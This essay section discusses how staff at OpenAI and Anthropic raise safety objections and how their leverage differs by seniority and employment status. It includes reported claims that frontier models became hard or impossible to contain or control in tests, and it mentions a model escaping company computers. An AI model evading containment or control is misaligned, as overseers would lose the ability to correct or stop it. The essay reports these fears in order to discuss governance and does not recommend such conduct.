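### Speaking freely and being heard

By late 2026, some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could keep their jobs after saying publicly that their employer might help kill everyone. But many arguments inside both companies were still unresolved in November, when Mills reported on fears about unreleased models.

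The sources said the most advanced internal models had become difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even in tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. The New Voice of Ukraine adds that some experts believed people could keep control of much stronger systems, while others wanted to pause training immediately.

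Leaders can't satisfy everyone in such a dispute. If 40% of the staff prefer the first option, 35% the second and 25% the third, any choice disappoints at least 60%. Staff can therefore lose an argument even when leaders listened. A better sign of being heard than winning is that someone with the power to decide understood the objection, answered it and said what new evidence would change the decision.

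The public record mostly contains outcomes rather than this kind of answer. Anthropic's pause on general releases resembles the first option. It protects the public from a dangerous release, but not from a model that escapes from the company's own computers. An employee worried about containment could reasonably feel that the company had acted on a different concern.

Speaking freely can make it harder to tell whose concerns leaders have heard. Once a chief executive has publicly agreed that AI could destroy humanity, an employee can repeat that warning without contradicting leadership. She may find it much harder to say that a particular test was inadequate and that a launch should be delayed.

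### Star researchers and everyone else

Elite researchers have leverage because they are scarce, and that scarcity has pushed pay packages for the most sought-after of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi. An OpenAI investor said chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

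Some of this evidence comes from people with a reason to exaggerate researchers' influence. Researchers may want credit for a policy, and an official whose negotiations have stalled may want to blame them. The mechanism is still plausible. In Hirschman's terms, managers listen more carefully to people whose exit would hurt the organization.

Suppose losing a star researcher would cost a lab $100 million and losing a junior tester would cost it $200,000. Each asks the lab to finish the biology test, which would cost $50,000 in computing time, and each is 10% likely to quit if refused. The expected cost of refusing is then $10 million for the star and $20,000 for the tester. A manager who looked only at these sums would finish the test for the star but not for the tester. If three testers asked together, the expected cost of refusing them would be $60,000, and the manager would agree. Junior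 staff therefore have more to gain from acting as a group.

Junior employees and contractors have more to fear than well-known scientists. A well-known scientist who loses her job will probably have offers within days. A junior engineer may have little saved and no vested shares, and if she is in the United States on an H-1B work visa, she normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor. Contractors have even less protection, because a lab can often end their work without dismissing anyone, and California's special protections for AI whistleblowers exclude them. *Pacing the Frontier* was a statement by employees, so it doesn't show whether contractors could have signed something similar without losing work.

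Even prominent researchers may have less protection from dismissal than their pay suggests. The three researchers OpenAI fired were well known in AI safety, and two of them had helped with the company's most important investigation of the year. A company may be slower to fire people who make its models more capable than people who find problems with the models, but three cases are too few to show that.

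Prominent researchers could use their influence to support others, such as a junior tester, while a decision is still open, whereas Coxon's colleagues supported him after he had left. The engineer can't collect a thousand signatures, because only six people know about the missing tasks and she shouldn't send the test log to the rest of the company. She might not need the signatures if one of the lab's best-known researchers asked the launch reviewers why the test stopped at 260 tasks.
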